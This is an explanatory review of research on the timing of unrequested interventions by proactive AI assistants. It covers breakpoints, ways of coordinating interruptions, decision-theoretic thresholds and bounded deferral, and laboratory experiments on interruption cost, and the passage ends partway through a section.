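# When proactive AI assistants should interrupt people at work

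## What an unrequested intervention is and how its timing can be set

A proactive assistant is software that decides when to offer help, whereas a reactive one waits for a request. An unrequested intervention is any suggestion, question, message or action that an assistant starts without being asked at that moment. People are often busy with something else when it arrives, so designers have to decide when the assistant may intervene as well as what it may offer. The problem is older than today's AI. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) cites 1979 work by Burton and Brown that treated the choice of when to interrupt as critical for computer tutors.

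Suppose a developer is halfway through writing a function when an AI assistant in the code editor finds a bug elsewhere in the same file. The assistant can report the bug immediately, when the developer next commits changes (records them in the project's history), or during a review at four o'clock, a time the developer chose that morning.

Writing the function is the developer's primary task, which is the work they are doing when the interruption arrives and intend to return to. If the assistant displays the bug at once, the developer has to read the message, judge whether the bug is real, perhaps fix it, and then find their place in a half-written line. The time between the end of the interruption and the return to the primary task is called the resumption lag. It is one part of the interruption cost, which includes any harm the interruption does to the person's work or state of mind. Some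 studies measure that cost in time or errors and others in annoyance or stress, so two papers that both report a lower interruption cost may have measured different things. An intervention is a false alarm if the developer wanted no message at all, for instance because the bug was already on a list of things to fix.

Waiting can also cause problems, because the developer may write another fifty lines that depend on the faulty ones, or commit the faulty code and go home. Bounded deferral is a compromise in which the assistant holds the message until the person is free, but no longer than a set limit, say twenty minutes. Choosing the limit means weighing the harm of interrupting against the harm of waiting, and decision theory supplies a rule for this based on expected loss.

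### Breakpoints

Delaying an interruption makes sense only if some moments are better than others for interrupting. Much of the research looks for better moments at breakpoints, the boundaries between meaningful units of a task. The concept comes from the psychology of event perception, which studies how people perceive continuous activity as a series of separate events. Zacks and Tversky (2001), in *Event structure in perception and conception*, compare events with objects, which also have parts. For example, making a bed includes putting on the sheet, which includes tucking in each corner.

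Iqbal and Bailey (2010), in *Oasis*, describe how Zacks and colleagues located the boundaries between events. Viewers watched videos of people folding clothes, washing dishes or making beds, and marked the boundaries between the largest meaningful units and between the smallest ones. The viewers generally agreed with one another, and the large boundaries lined up with small ones more often than chance would predict, as expected if small events nest inside large ones. Observers in this line of research say they use cues such as a finished action, a change of pace and a shift to a different object.

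Iqbal and Bailey carried the idea over to computer work and added a level in the middle. Their examples from programming are these:

- **Coarse:** the developer leaves the programming task and turns to a media player.
- **Medium:** the developer moves from one source file to another in the same project.
- **Fine:** the developer stops editing code and starts compiling and debugging it.

Compiling and debugging usually belong to the same small piece of work as the editing just before them, but some programmers might have put the last two examples the other way round, since a compile can feel like more of a pause than opening another file. The examples don't include a commit, which would often count as a medium boundary. But some developers commit every few minutes and others once at the end of the day, so commits can mark units of work of very different sizes.

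In the middle of a unit of work, a developer has to remember which variable holds what, which condition comes next and why. At a breakpoint, the boundary between units, they no longer need much of this information, so an interruption should make them forget less that matters. By the same reasoning, a coarse breakpoint should be safer than a fine one, but coarse breakpoints come less often, so a message held for one may be delayed a long time.

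### Four methods of coordinating an interruption

There is also the matter of who decides. McFarlane (1999), in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, distinguished four methods, using the example of a person who supervises a robotic driver while talking to a passenger. The 2002 paper has an example closer to present-day assistants: an operator steers an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents look for information that could affect the mission and send alerts about it. Applied to the developer's bug, the methods look like this:

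| Method | Who decides the moment | The developer's bug | What the assistant must know about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The assistant, as soon as it has something | A dialog box covers the function and demands an answer | Nothing |
| Negotiated | The person, after a brief announcement | A mark appears in the margin and the developer opens it or leaves it | What kind of signal the person will notice |
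| Mediated | A go-between, such as a second program | The go-between holds the bug until the developer seems free | How busy the person is from moment to moment |
| Scheduled | An agreement made beforehand | The bug waits for the four o'clock review | The agreed times |

Immediate interruption is sometimes useful, as with the robotic driver, because a driving error does more harm than a broken-off conversation. A bug that is deleting customer records while the developer types would be a similar case.

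Negotiation imitates how people handle interruptions from each other. McFarlane and Latorella (2002), in a survey of research on interruption, list four responses that an interface can allow: handle the matter now, agree to handle it later, refuse, or ignore it. A pop-up with only "fix" and "dismiss" buttons leaves out agreeing to handle it later. The survey also describes a situation almost identical to the developer's, for which Oberg and Notkin built a Pascal editor in 1992 with a debugger running in the background. When the debugger found an error, the editor coloured it in the text and let the programmer carry on. The colour grew stronger as the error aged, and faster for important errors, so the pressure to deal with a bug rose gradually.

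Oasis, the system that Iqbal and Bailey built, is a mediator. When a new message arrives, an email program sends Oasis a request to hold the notification until the next coarse, medium or fine breakpoint. Oasis monitors what the person is doing on the computer and signals the email program when such a breakpoint arrives. The person no longer has to decide when to be interrupted, but somebody has to supervise the mediator. McFarlane and Latorella take that objection from Kirlik (1993) and add that a badly designed mediator can disrupt people more than the interruptions it manages. For example, a developer who suspects that the software is holding back notifications about serious bugs will start interrupting their own work to check the queue.

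Scheduling lets people expect interruptions. McFarlane and Latorella retell the case of a university physicist whose students kept coming in with questions. The physicist posted a timetable on the office door. Students could interrupt for five seconds from 8 to 10 in the morning, and for up to five minutes from 10 to noon. They could meet with the physicist on demand from 1 to 3, but nobody could interrupt from 3 to 5. Students could follow the timetable without knowing what the physicist was doing at any given minute. The rules still had to be somewhat flexible because the physicist was taking part in the students' research.

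### Fixed triggers, learned timing models and user-set schedules

Designers of AI assistants mostly choose among three ways to time an unrequested intervention, and these do not correspond one to one to McFarlane's methods.

A fixed trigger is a rule, written in advance, that fires on a set event such as a code commit or five minutes of inactivity. If the assistant opens a dialog box as soon as the bug is discovered, the interruption is immediate. If the trigger is the commit, the rule works as a very simple mediator, holding the message until a moment when the designer guessed people would be free. The software only has to detect the event and needs no information about this particular developer, so it may interrupt someone who commits in the middle of a thought. Buschek (2020), in *Timing AI in HCI*, points out that someone has to select such triggers by hand, probably afresh for each application,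 and suspects that this is why so many products settle for simple patterns like an always-visible suggestion panel.

Some rules are more elaborate. For the mediated condition of a laboratory experiment, McFarlane wrote one that estimated a video game player's workload from the number of characters on the screen. With at most one character, the program let interruptions through. With two characters, it held interruptions until more than two were waiting. That limit rose to four with three characters and to six with four or more. This resembles bounded deferral, but it limits the number of waiting interruptions instead of the waiting time.

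A learned timing model replaces the handwritten rule with a model that researchers train on activity data to predict whether now is a good moment. It is also a mediator, and it needs the most information about the user. It needs a running record of behaviour, which might include typing, pauses, switches between windows or even the direction of gaze. It also needs some indication of which past moments were good ones, and here designers have to choose what "good" means. Buschek sketches three possibilities for a writing assistant:

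- It could learn to take turns, offering text only when the writer seems to have finished, and treat a deleted suggestion as a sign of bad timing.
- It could learn to minimise interruption, and count it as a failure when the writer stops typing but ignores the suggestion.
- It could learn to maximise usefulness, on the assumption that any moment will do if the help is valuable enough, for example when the writer keeps reworking the same sentence.

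Three models trained on the same writer, each with one of these goals, could easily differ in whether they interrupt at the same pause. Readers can therefore infer little about a system's timing from the label "learned" unless they also know what its makers rewarded.

With a user-set schedule, the person chooses times or conditions in advance, like the four o'clock review. This is McFarlane's scheduled method, and the assistant needs only the person's instructions. But the user must predict in the morning what the afternoon will be like, and remember to change the setting when the prediction is wrong. A user-set schedule may differ from a fixed trigger only in who wrote the rule. Either a designer or a developer could write "Tell me after each commit", but a developer who wrote it knows why the message has come and how to stop it.

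Negotiation does not correspond to a fixed trigger, a learned model or a schedule, because it concerns what happens once the moment to interrupt arrives. Any of the three can lead to a dialog box or an unobtrusive mark in the margin. If a study compares a fixed trigger that opens a window with a learned model that lights up an icon, it varies both the timing and the manner of interrupting, so any difference in the results could come from either.

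### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

Office software has interrupted people for decades, mostly to announce outside events such as an incoming email. An assistant built on a language model can comment on almost anything a person is working on, so it could interrupt far more often. During 2025 and 2026, assistants that act unprompted reached coding tools, team chat (Google's Team Agent is one example) and consumer apps. In *Profoundly Proactive*, an investor's commentary on the consumer products, Siegler (2026) argues that they work because of their unprompted messages, since many people do not know what to ask for, but warns that too many messages will lead users to switch the service off. Siegler reports that Meta's Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch. OpenAI's rival, Dots, is also available in Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to Keverenge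 (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. By December 2026 it was on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, so some people at work will have a proactive assistant that they did not choose.

### What the evidence measures

Studies of interruption timing use several kinds of measurement. Laboratory experiments can measure the resumption lag or the time to finish the primary task, and they can count errors. They also ask participants how they feel, usually through ratings of annoyance, frustration or mental effort. To test timing models, researchers have either the person at work or an outside observer label moments as good or bad for an interruption, then check how often the model's predictions match these labels. Field studies and product logs count clicks, which are used to calculate the engagement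 rate, the share of interventions that a person opens or acts on rather than dismisses or ignores. Interviews and diaries add people's own accounts of what helped and what hindered them.

These measures can give different results for the same event. Suppose the developer closes the bug message after one second, then needs thirty seconds to remember where they were in the function. The product log records a dismissal, a stopwatch shows thirty seconds of resumption lag, and the developer may not remember the episode in an interview the following week. A high engagement rate can overstate how welcome messages are, because people also click on a message when it covers the code they want to read. False alarms are harder to count because a log doesn't record what the person wanted. Somebody has to ask the person or judge from outside, and asking at the time interrupts them again.

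## Theory: weighing the cost of interrupting against the cost of waiting

Decision theory gives each possible outcome a number, its utility. The best option has the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this to software in which either the user or the program can start an action. The test system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft Outlook, an email and calendar program. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want a meeting scheduled. It could then draft an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

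### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz rates outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers below are illustrative, but they follow the order Horvitz considers typical, in which an unwanted question does less harm than an unwanted action, and a question before a wanted action is a small nuisance.

| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User does not want one |
|---|---|---|
| Draft it | 1 | 0 |
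| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Doing nothing still scores 0.4 when the user wants an appointment, because they can make one by hand.

Let p be the probability that the user wants an appointment. The expected utility of drafting it is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, and the expected utility of doing nothing is 0.4p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p. The two are equal at p = 1/1.6 = 0.625, so if LookOut could not ask questions, it should draft the appointment whenever p is above 0.625.

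Asking has an expected utility of 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 + 0.2p. To maximize expected utility, LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.375, ask when p is between 0.375 and 0.875, and draft when p is above 0.875.

If the assistant cannot ask the user, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from missed help, which here is 1/(1 + 0.6), or 0.625. Changing either loss moves the threshold. On a large screen, an unwanted appointment window covers less of the user's work, so its utility might rise from 0 to 0.4, and the threshold would fall to 0.5. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, because a false alarm is then worse, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because missed help is then worse. LookOut let users control how readily the assistant acted by entering their own utilities or setting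 the two thresholds directly.

A person may need help and still turn it down. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore estimate two probabilities, that the person needs help and that they would accept the offer. Their system intervenes only if the probability of acceptance is at least

C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of missed help and p_need the probability of need. With the losses from the example (1 and 0.6), the required probability of acceptance is 0.625 when the need is certain and 0.77 when it is a coin toss.

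### The price of a delayed message

Horvitz's rule compares intervening now with not intervening. LookOut handled delay separately, by waiting longer before offering help with longer emails so that people had time to read them. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999), which covers email alerts, includes delay in the comparison itself.

One is the expected cost of alerting the person now:

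Σ C(A, F) × p(F | E)

A is the kind of alert, F is a state of attention such as writing or browsing, and C(A, F) is the cost of that alert in that state. E is the evidence about the person's attention, such as their calendar, their typing and the sound in the room. The sum runs over all the states of attention. The benefit of an alert is the value the message would otherwise lose between now and when the person would have checked their email anyway. An alert is worth sending if its benefit is greater than its cost.

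Suppose an assistant could alert someone to a new email. There is a 60% chance that the person is writing, when an alert would cost 50 cents, and a 40% chance that they are browsing, when it would cost 5 cents, so the expected cost of an alert is 32 cents. There is a 20% chance that the email is urgent and loses 5 cents of value a minute, and otherwise it loses nothing, so the expected loss from waiting is 1 cent a minute. If the person will check email in 20 minutes, an alert would save only 20 cents and the assistant should wait, but if they won't check for an hour, it would save 60 cents and the assistant should send it.

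Grouping messages can also make an interruption worthwhile. If three such messages would each otherwise wait 20 minutes, delivering them together now is worth 60 cents, while one longer alert costs perhaps 40. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values can overstate the benefit, since messages that arrive in a row may be about the same thing.

Their evidence mostly concerns the urgency of messages. One author scored 200 emails by hand, and the scores correlated at 0.9 with the urgency computed by their prototype, Priorities. This is encouraging, but the scores come from one person who helped build the system. The researchers built their probability model of attention by hand and did not test whether the resulting alerts left anyone better off.

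### Bounded deferral

A person who is busy now may be free in a minute. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) works out how long a system should wait for a busy person to become free. It assumes that a person is either busy or free, and that interrupting does harm only when the person is busy. The system holds a message until the person is free or a time limit, t, runs out.

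The calculation uses these symbols:

- **c** is the cost of interrupting a busy person.
- **f(t)** is the value the message has lost if the person sees it t seconds after it arrived, and **f′(t)** is the rate of loss at that moment.
- **g(t)** is the probability that the person is still busy after t seconds.
- **−g′(s)** is the rate at which that probability falls at time s, in other words the probability per second of becoming free just then.
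- **W(t)** is the expected total cost of choosing the limit t.

The total is

W(t) = (c + f(t)) g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ −g′(s) f(s) ds

The first part covers the case in which the person is still busy at the limit, so both the interruption and the full delay count. The integral adds up the cases in which the person becomes free at an earlier time s, when only the delay up to s counts.

To find the best limit, differentiate. The first part gives f′(t)g(t) + cg′(t) + f(t)g′(t), and the integral gives −g′(t)f(t), which cancels the last of those terms. What remains is

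W′(t) = f′(t) g(t) + c g′(t)

While this is negative, a slightly longer limit lowers the expected cost. Dividing by g(t) gives a more intuitive version: keep waiting as long as

f′(t) < c × (−g′(t) / g(t))

The fraction is the chance per second that a person who is still busy becomes free. If that chance is 2% and an interruption costs 100 cents, another second of waiting saves 2 cents on average. The system should wait if the message loses less than 2 cents of value during that second.

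### How long people stay busy

The value of deferral depends on how quickly busy periods end. One dataset Achlioptas and Horvitz used came from an earlier study that filmed two Microsoft employees in their offices for five hours each. The employees watched the recordings and labelled each stretch as having a low, medium or high cost of interruption. They also said how much they would pay to avoid an interruption in each state. One, a program manager, was in the high-cost state 20% of the time, in stretches averaging 21 seconds. The other, a software developer, was in it 29% of the time, in stretches averaging 202 seconds. The average length differed nearly tenfold between the two, so a single limit on deferral for everyone looks unwise.

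The larger dataset came from 113 Microsoft employees who used a prototype system for routing phone calls. They had written their own rules for what counted as busy, based on the program in use and whether a microphone picked up conversation. Over three working days, between 10 am and 4 pm, the logs recorded 4,803 busy periods. These periods lasted 43.12 seconds on average (standard deviation 51.79 seconds), and most ended within one or two minutes.

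A companion paper by Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, treats these durations as an upper bound on the wait, since a message usually arrives partway through a busy period. For the two filmed employees, both papers roughly halve the average duration, to 11 and 101 seconds. Halving is correct only if a person's busy periods are all equally long, because a message that arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long busy period than in a short one. The average wait is the sum of the squared mean and the squared standard deviation, divided by twice the mean. For the 113 employees this gives about 53 seconds, which is longer than the average busy period but still short enough for deferral to be practical.

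The companion paper also compared one week of two employees' email with logs of when they were busy. A four-minute limit would have cut the number of alerts reaching them while busy from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other. Nobody worked with the deferred alerts, so we can't know from these figures whether the employees would have got more done or missed anything. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani then added controls to Priorities that let users set a different limit for low, medium and high urgency, next to a forecast of the interruptions they should expect. This combines limits set by the user with an automatic estimate of urgency.

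### A worked example

Suppose busy periods last 43 seconds on average and that the chance of becoming free is the same in every second. Then g(t) = e^(−λt), with λ = 1/43, or about 2.3% a second. If an interruption costs 100 cents, another second of waiting saves 100/43, or about 2.33 cents. The table compares the expected cost, in cents, of three ways to handle three messages.

| Message | Interrupt at once | Wait up to 60 seconds | Wait until free |
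|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 1 cent a second | 100 | 57 | 43 |
| Loses 5 cents a second | 100 | 187 | 215 |
| Loses nothing for 60 seconds, then 300 cents at once | 100 | 25 | 74 |

The message that loses 1 cent a second should wait until the person is free, at an expected cost of 1 × 43 = 43 cents. The one that loses 5 cents a second should go out immediately, because waiting would cost 5 × 43 = 215 cents on average. If the loss is steady and the person's chance of becoming free is constant, waiting for a limited time and then interrupting can't be the best choice, because its expected cost always falls between the costs of interrupting immediately and waiting until the person is free.

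The third message has a deadline. It might be a request to approve a software release before the release window closes in a minute. Waiting costs nothing before the deadline, so the system should wait until just before it and interrupt only if the person is still busy. The chance of that is about 25%, and an interruption costs 100 cents, so the expected cost is about 25 cents. Waiting past the deadline would carry the same chance of losing 300 cents, for an expected cost of about 75 cents. If missing the deadline cost only 80 cents, the system should let it pass, since interrupting would cost more.

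Achlioptas and Horvitz offer a shortcut for messages that lose value slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The system finds the times at which f′(t) equals λc, which is 2.33 cents a second in this example, and if there are fewer than two, it waits until the person is free. This assumes that the loss starts out slow. A report of a live outage might instead lose 5 cents a second at first and gradually less after that, following f′(t) = 5e^(−t/200). Its rate of loss passes 2.33 only once, so the system would wait, at an expected cost of about 177 cents, even though interrupting at once would cost 100. Comparing the result with c, the cost of interrupting immediately, fixes this, and Achlioptas and Horvitz include that option in their general analysis.

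The constant chance of becoming free is also a simplification. It implies that the standard deviation of busy periods equals their mean, but the recorded periods varied more than that, probably because people who have already been busy for a while tend to stay busy. In that case, even a message that loses value at a steady rate can have a finite best limit on how long it waits. The message losing 1 cent a second should wait while the chance of becoming free is above 1% a second, and interrupt once the chance drops below that for good.

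### Where the assumptions are weak

Bounded deferral treats an interruption as harmless once the person counts as free. But someone who has just stopped typing may be planning the next paragraph, and someone between tasks may want a rest. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a study in which participants judged 14 scenarios. In it, 26.7% were willing to accept correct help that competed with their current tasks, while 97.8% were willing to accept help prepared overnight, even if it needed revision in the morning. When immediate help needed only ten minutes of review and neither competed with their work nor endangered a deadline, 64.4% still preferred the overnight version. Participants were judging imagined situations and might choose differently at their desks, but their answers cast doubt on the assumption that interrupting an unoccupied person is harmless.

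The cost c is also the same whatever the message contains. A developer writing a function may hardly mind hearing about a bug in it, because they already have the relevant code in mind, but a bug in another part of the project would force them to recall different code. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* lets the cost vary with the kind of alert and the person's state, but it has no term for how closely the message relates to the task. Making c depend on the message could add such a term to bounded deferral, but someone would have to measure the cost, and researchers disagree about whether to count time, errors or annoyance.

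The system must also know whether the person is busy. The 113 employees defined this themselves, with rules about programs and conversation that could easily miss someone reading on paper. Later systems predict it from desktop activity. Errors in such estimates can make a more refined rule do worse than a crude one. Fu and colleagues tested three decision rules on recorded user activity, using a model whose probabilities they had not yet corrected. They scored the rules with F1, which combines the share of interventions that were wanted with the share of wanted interventions that the system made. A fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 80.74. A threshold that varied with the estimated need scored 70.29, though it should do better in theory. One based on the two costs alone scored 46.83. The varying threshold depends on the estimate of need at every decision, so each error in that estimate also shifts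 the threshold.

Fu and colleagues also point out that the costs they assign stay constant during an interaction, although missed help does more harm near a deadline and a false alarm does less once someone is visibly stuck. An interruption can also affect how people respond to later ones. *When not to help* (Steyvers, 2025) models users who stop engaging with an AI, or turn it off, after too much unnecessary help. The modelled AI estimates how well the user would do alone and weighs the improvement it could offer against the risk of losing their attention. In simulations, this worked better than always helping or never helping. Whether it would work with real users depends on whether they lose interest in the way the model assumes.

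### Silence, questions and the option to wait

Steyvers used a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which the system sees only part of the situation and each choice affects what comes next. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, use the same framework to organise the research on proactive assistance. At each moment their assistant can remain silent, ask a question, offer help that the person may reject, or take an action such as changing a file. It compares the best available intervention with silence:

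Δ = (value of the best permitted intervention now) − (value of silence now)

The assistant intervenes only if Δ is above zero. The value of each choice includes everything expected to follow from it, so the value of silence includes the chance to learn more and intervene later, which economists call an option value. Horvitz's thresholds are a special case in which there is only one decision and only the user's need varies.

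In the example of the developer's bug, the option to wait can change the decision. Suppose a report gains 10 points if the developer doesn't know about the bug and loses 10 points if they do, and the assistant estimates a 60% chance that they don't know. Reporting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, which is better than the 0 points from never reporting. But in a minute the developer will finish running the tests, and what they do next will show whether they know. If the report is still worth 8 points by then, waiting and reporting only if they don't know has an expected value of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points. Δ is 2 − 4.8 = −2.8, so the assistant should stay silent for now.

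Tang and colleagues treat permission differently from the other costs. If the user hasn't authorised an action, no expected benefit can justify it, though the assistant may still ask for authorisation. Their definition of a proactive intervention excludes a timer the user set, because the user has already decided when it will go off.

Other systems treat silence as an action the model can choose. In *PASK* (2026), the model chooses at every step between silence, quick help and full assistance, and its objective is the total benefit of helping minus a weighted cost of interruptions. In *See, Foresee, Act*, Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026) built a shop assistant that predicts the results of holding back and of each way of approaching a customer. On 509 test cases, it chose the preferred action 63.65% of the time. When the researchers removed the prediction for holding back but kept the option,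 accuracy fell to 47.94%. The training cases were mostly synthetic and the preferred actions came from rules and expert judgement, so the test measures agreement with those rules and judgements, not whether customers were happier.

A question also interrupts the user, so asking needs its own calculation. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) define the value of a question as the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision now. The assistant should ask only if this exceeds the cost to the user. In the bug example, a reliable answer to "Do you know about this bug?" would let the assistant report only when the report is useful, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. Deciding now is worth 2 points, so the question is worth 4. If asking costs 3 points, the assistant should ask under this rule, for a net value of 6 − 3 = 3 points.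 Waiting is worth more, at 4.8 points, but the rule leaves it out because Dong and colleagues' assistant must either ask or commit to a decision. With waiting included, asking is the best choice in this example only if it costs less than 1.2 points.

Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. The researchers set the cost of a question themselves in each condition, so the results show how well the assistant uses a known cost. The tests did not measure how large that cost is for someone at work.

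The calculation changes again when several agents compete for one person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search records for it, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. The model separates the cost of notifying the person from the cost of answering. An agent that finds the answer in the meantime can withdraw its question so that the person doesn't have to answer it.

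One result is that an agent with plenty of other work may do well to ask early, because it can carry on while the question waits. Another is that no ranking of questions is optimal if it scores each agent separately, since answering one question delays all the others. In simulations, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other had costs 18–31% lower on average than three standard rules. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) gives an everyday example of this difficulty. A personal assistant receives a critical warning from work, messages from family about a school event and a reminder that the user hasn't moved for hours. The work warning should come first, unless the family messages are about an injured child.

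All of these calculations need an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, but ordinary use of an assistant provides one-sided evidence. As Tang and colleagues explain, the data include users' rejections of poor suggestions but don't show whether users needed help when the assistant stayed silent. An assistant trained only on acceptances will favour moments when people readily say yes, and may overlook people who would have benefited. Tang and colleagues suggest randomly varying whether an assistant intervenes at real decision points, where this is safe and ethical, and comparing the outcomes.

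## Laboratory experiments on the moment of interruption

Psychologists and interface researchers have tested whether the timing of an interruption matters by interrupting people at chosen points during short computer tasks and recording how quickly they resume and how they feel. The experiments mostly find that timing matters, but better timing saves a few seconds at most, and some of the best-known results are weaker than they first appear.

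### Why the moment should matter

Many of these experiments draw on a theory of how people remember what they were about to do, which Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, developed. In their theory a goal is a mental note of an intention, such as "handle the empty list next". Every goal has a level of activation, and when people ask themselves what they were doing, the most active goal comes to mind. Activation is given by

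m = ln(n / √T)

where m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal since forming it, and T is the goal's age in seconds.

The formula simplifies one from ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and thinking. In ACT-R, each past retrieval contributes 1/√t, where t is the time since that retrieval, and activation is the logarithm of the total. If the n retrievals are spread evenly over T seconds, the total is about 2n/√T. Altmann and Trafton drop the 2 because it raises the activation of every goal equally.

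Suppose a developer concentrates for two seconds on the empty-list case. Altmann and Trafton assume that someone concentrating on a goal can retrieve it every tenth of a second, so n is 20 and the activation is ln(20/√2) = 2.65. Then a message about a bug covers the screen. The developer spends two seconds forming a new goal, to judge the bug, and retrieves it ten more times over the next 18 seconds of work. When the message closes, the old goal's activation has fallen to ln(20/√22) = 1.45, while the new one's is ln(30/√20) = 1.90, so the developer is still thinking about the bug. The real gap should be wider, roughly 0.7, because the simplified formula assumes evenly spaced retrievals and the developer didn't retrieve the old goal during the interruption.

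To get the old goal back, the developer needs a cue, such as the half-written line. A cue works only if the person had it in mind together with the goal before the interruption. A few seconds between an alert and the interruption, such as while a phone is ringing, can therefore help people by giving them time to finish a step or find a cue. A window that opens without warning takes those seconds away. But in *The mazing race* (2023), a series of three experiments with a maze-like task, time to prepare helped only when participants had a clear strategy.

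The formula has no term for a person's position in a task, so it doesn't predict by itself that breakpoints are better moments to interrupt. Monk, Boehm-Davis and Trafton (2004) argue in *Recovering From Interruptions* that people should resume more slowly when interrupted in the middle of a step than at a boundary, because they have to remember the current operation, its place in the sequence and the next operation. Altmann and Trafton had tested their theory on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs, so the prediction about interruptions still needed its own experiments.

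### News alerts during editing, video and search tasks

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, began by having 25 people watch screen recordings of three tasks. The viewers noted coarse breakpoints the first time and fine ones the second, and agreed with each other 60–80% of the time. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments for an interruption would be breakpoints that many viewers had noted, and the worst would be in the middle of small steps that few viewers described in the same way. This gave them the following moments:

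- **Editing:** Participants corrected a document of short film reviews. The best moment was just after a correction, and the worst was while they were making one.
- **Video summary:** Participants watched a clip of about 1 minute 45 seconds and wrote a paragraph about it. The best moment was after they finished writing but before they saved the file, and the worst was during the clip.
- **Search:** Participants looked for a publication on a professor's website and copied the citation into a document. The best moment was after copying it but before saving, and the worst was while they were looking through the list of publications.

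Sixteen students then did each kind of task four times: once with an interruption at the best moment, once at the worst moment, once at a random moment, and once with no interruption. Each interruption was a full-screen window showing the first paragraph of a news story, and the student had to choose the right title from three options. An experimenter watched the student's screen from another computer and sent the interruption by hand. After each task, students rated their experience on scales from 0 to 5.

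| Rating | Worst moment compared with best | Random moment compared with best |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 56% higher (significant) | 43% higher (not significant) |
| Frustration | 49% higher (significant) | 20% higher (not significant) |
| Time pressure | 55% higher (significant) | 37% higher (significant) |

Annoyance was 56% higher when the software interrupted at the worst moments than at the best, which makes the reduction from worst to best 36%, not the 56% given in the paper's introduction. The effect is still large, with an average difference 0.93 times the standard deviation of the differences for individual students (t = 3.73 with 16 people). Students also rated the software 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments than at the worst.

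The comparison with random moments is probably more useful to a designer, because software that ignores timing will interrupt at all sorts of moments, and only sometimes at the worst ones. In this comparison, the difference in annoyance was not statistically significant. With 16 students, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference, but it is weak evidence that well-timed alerts are less annoying than alerts that ignore timing.

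The timing of alerts also had no significant effect on how quickly students got back to work afterward (resumption lag) or on the total time they spent on the task. Adamczyk and Bailey point out that they logged events only to the second, so they could have missed smaller differences.

The choice of moments also makes the ratings harder to interpret. In the video task, an alert at the worst moment hid the clip, and many students turned the sound down until they had dealt with the news story. They may have been annoyed about missing the video rather than losing their place. Two of the three best moments came just before saving, when there was almost nothing left to remember. The results might therefore reflect being nearly finished as much as being at a breakpoint.

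### Mental workload

A second experiment, reported in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2005), did find a difference in resumption lag. Iqbal and Bailey chose the moments for interruption based on their earlier pupil measurements, which indicated mental effort during similar tasks. Both the best and the worst moments were boundaries between steps, but workload was lowest at the best ones and highest at the worst.

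Twelve people planned routes, edited documents and sorted emails into folders. In the route task, they looked up distances and fares on a map and entered them in a table. The best moment to interrupt was after they completed the second route and before they chose the shorter or cheaper one. The worst was between recalling a piece of information and entering it. The interruption was again a news story that needed a title, and its window covered the main work area.

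After an interruption at the best moments, people took 2.06 seconds on average to make their first useful keystroke or mouse movement. They took 5.66 seconds after random moments and 6.69 after the worst, both significantly longer. Annoyance averaged 1.69 at the best moments, 2.07 at the worst and 2.35 at random ones, but neither difference from the best quite reached significance. Adamczyk and Bailey had instead found a clear effect on annoyance and a doubtful one on resumption.

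The experiment suggests that a boundary between steps isn't always a good moment to interrupt. A developer who has just looked up a function's name and is about to type it is between two steps, but an interruption then would make them forget the name. A system that waits for any fine breakpoint (a boundary between small steps) could easily interrupt at such a moment.

The time savings are also modest. Interrupting people at the best moments rather than at random saved 3.6 seconds per interruption, or 72 seconds a day for someone interrupted 20 times. Iqbal and Bailey accept that a single well-timed interruption may make no practical difference, but expect the benefits to add up over weeks or months. If they do, the reason will probably be fewer errors or less stress, since a minute a day is hard to notice.

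### Errors, annoyance and anxiety

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, measured errors and anxiety as well as time and annoyance. They divided 50 people into two equal groups. Everyone did 18 tasks of about 30 seconds each, such as adding four-digit numbers, counting words in a table or filling in a registration form. Two out of every three tasks came with a side task of about 20 seconds, either choosing a title for a news story or deciding whether to buy or sell shares. One group got the side task about halfway through the main task and the other just after finishing it, so both groups did the same amount of work.

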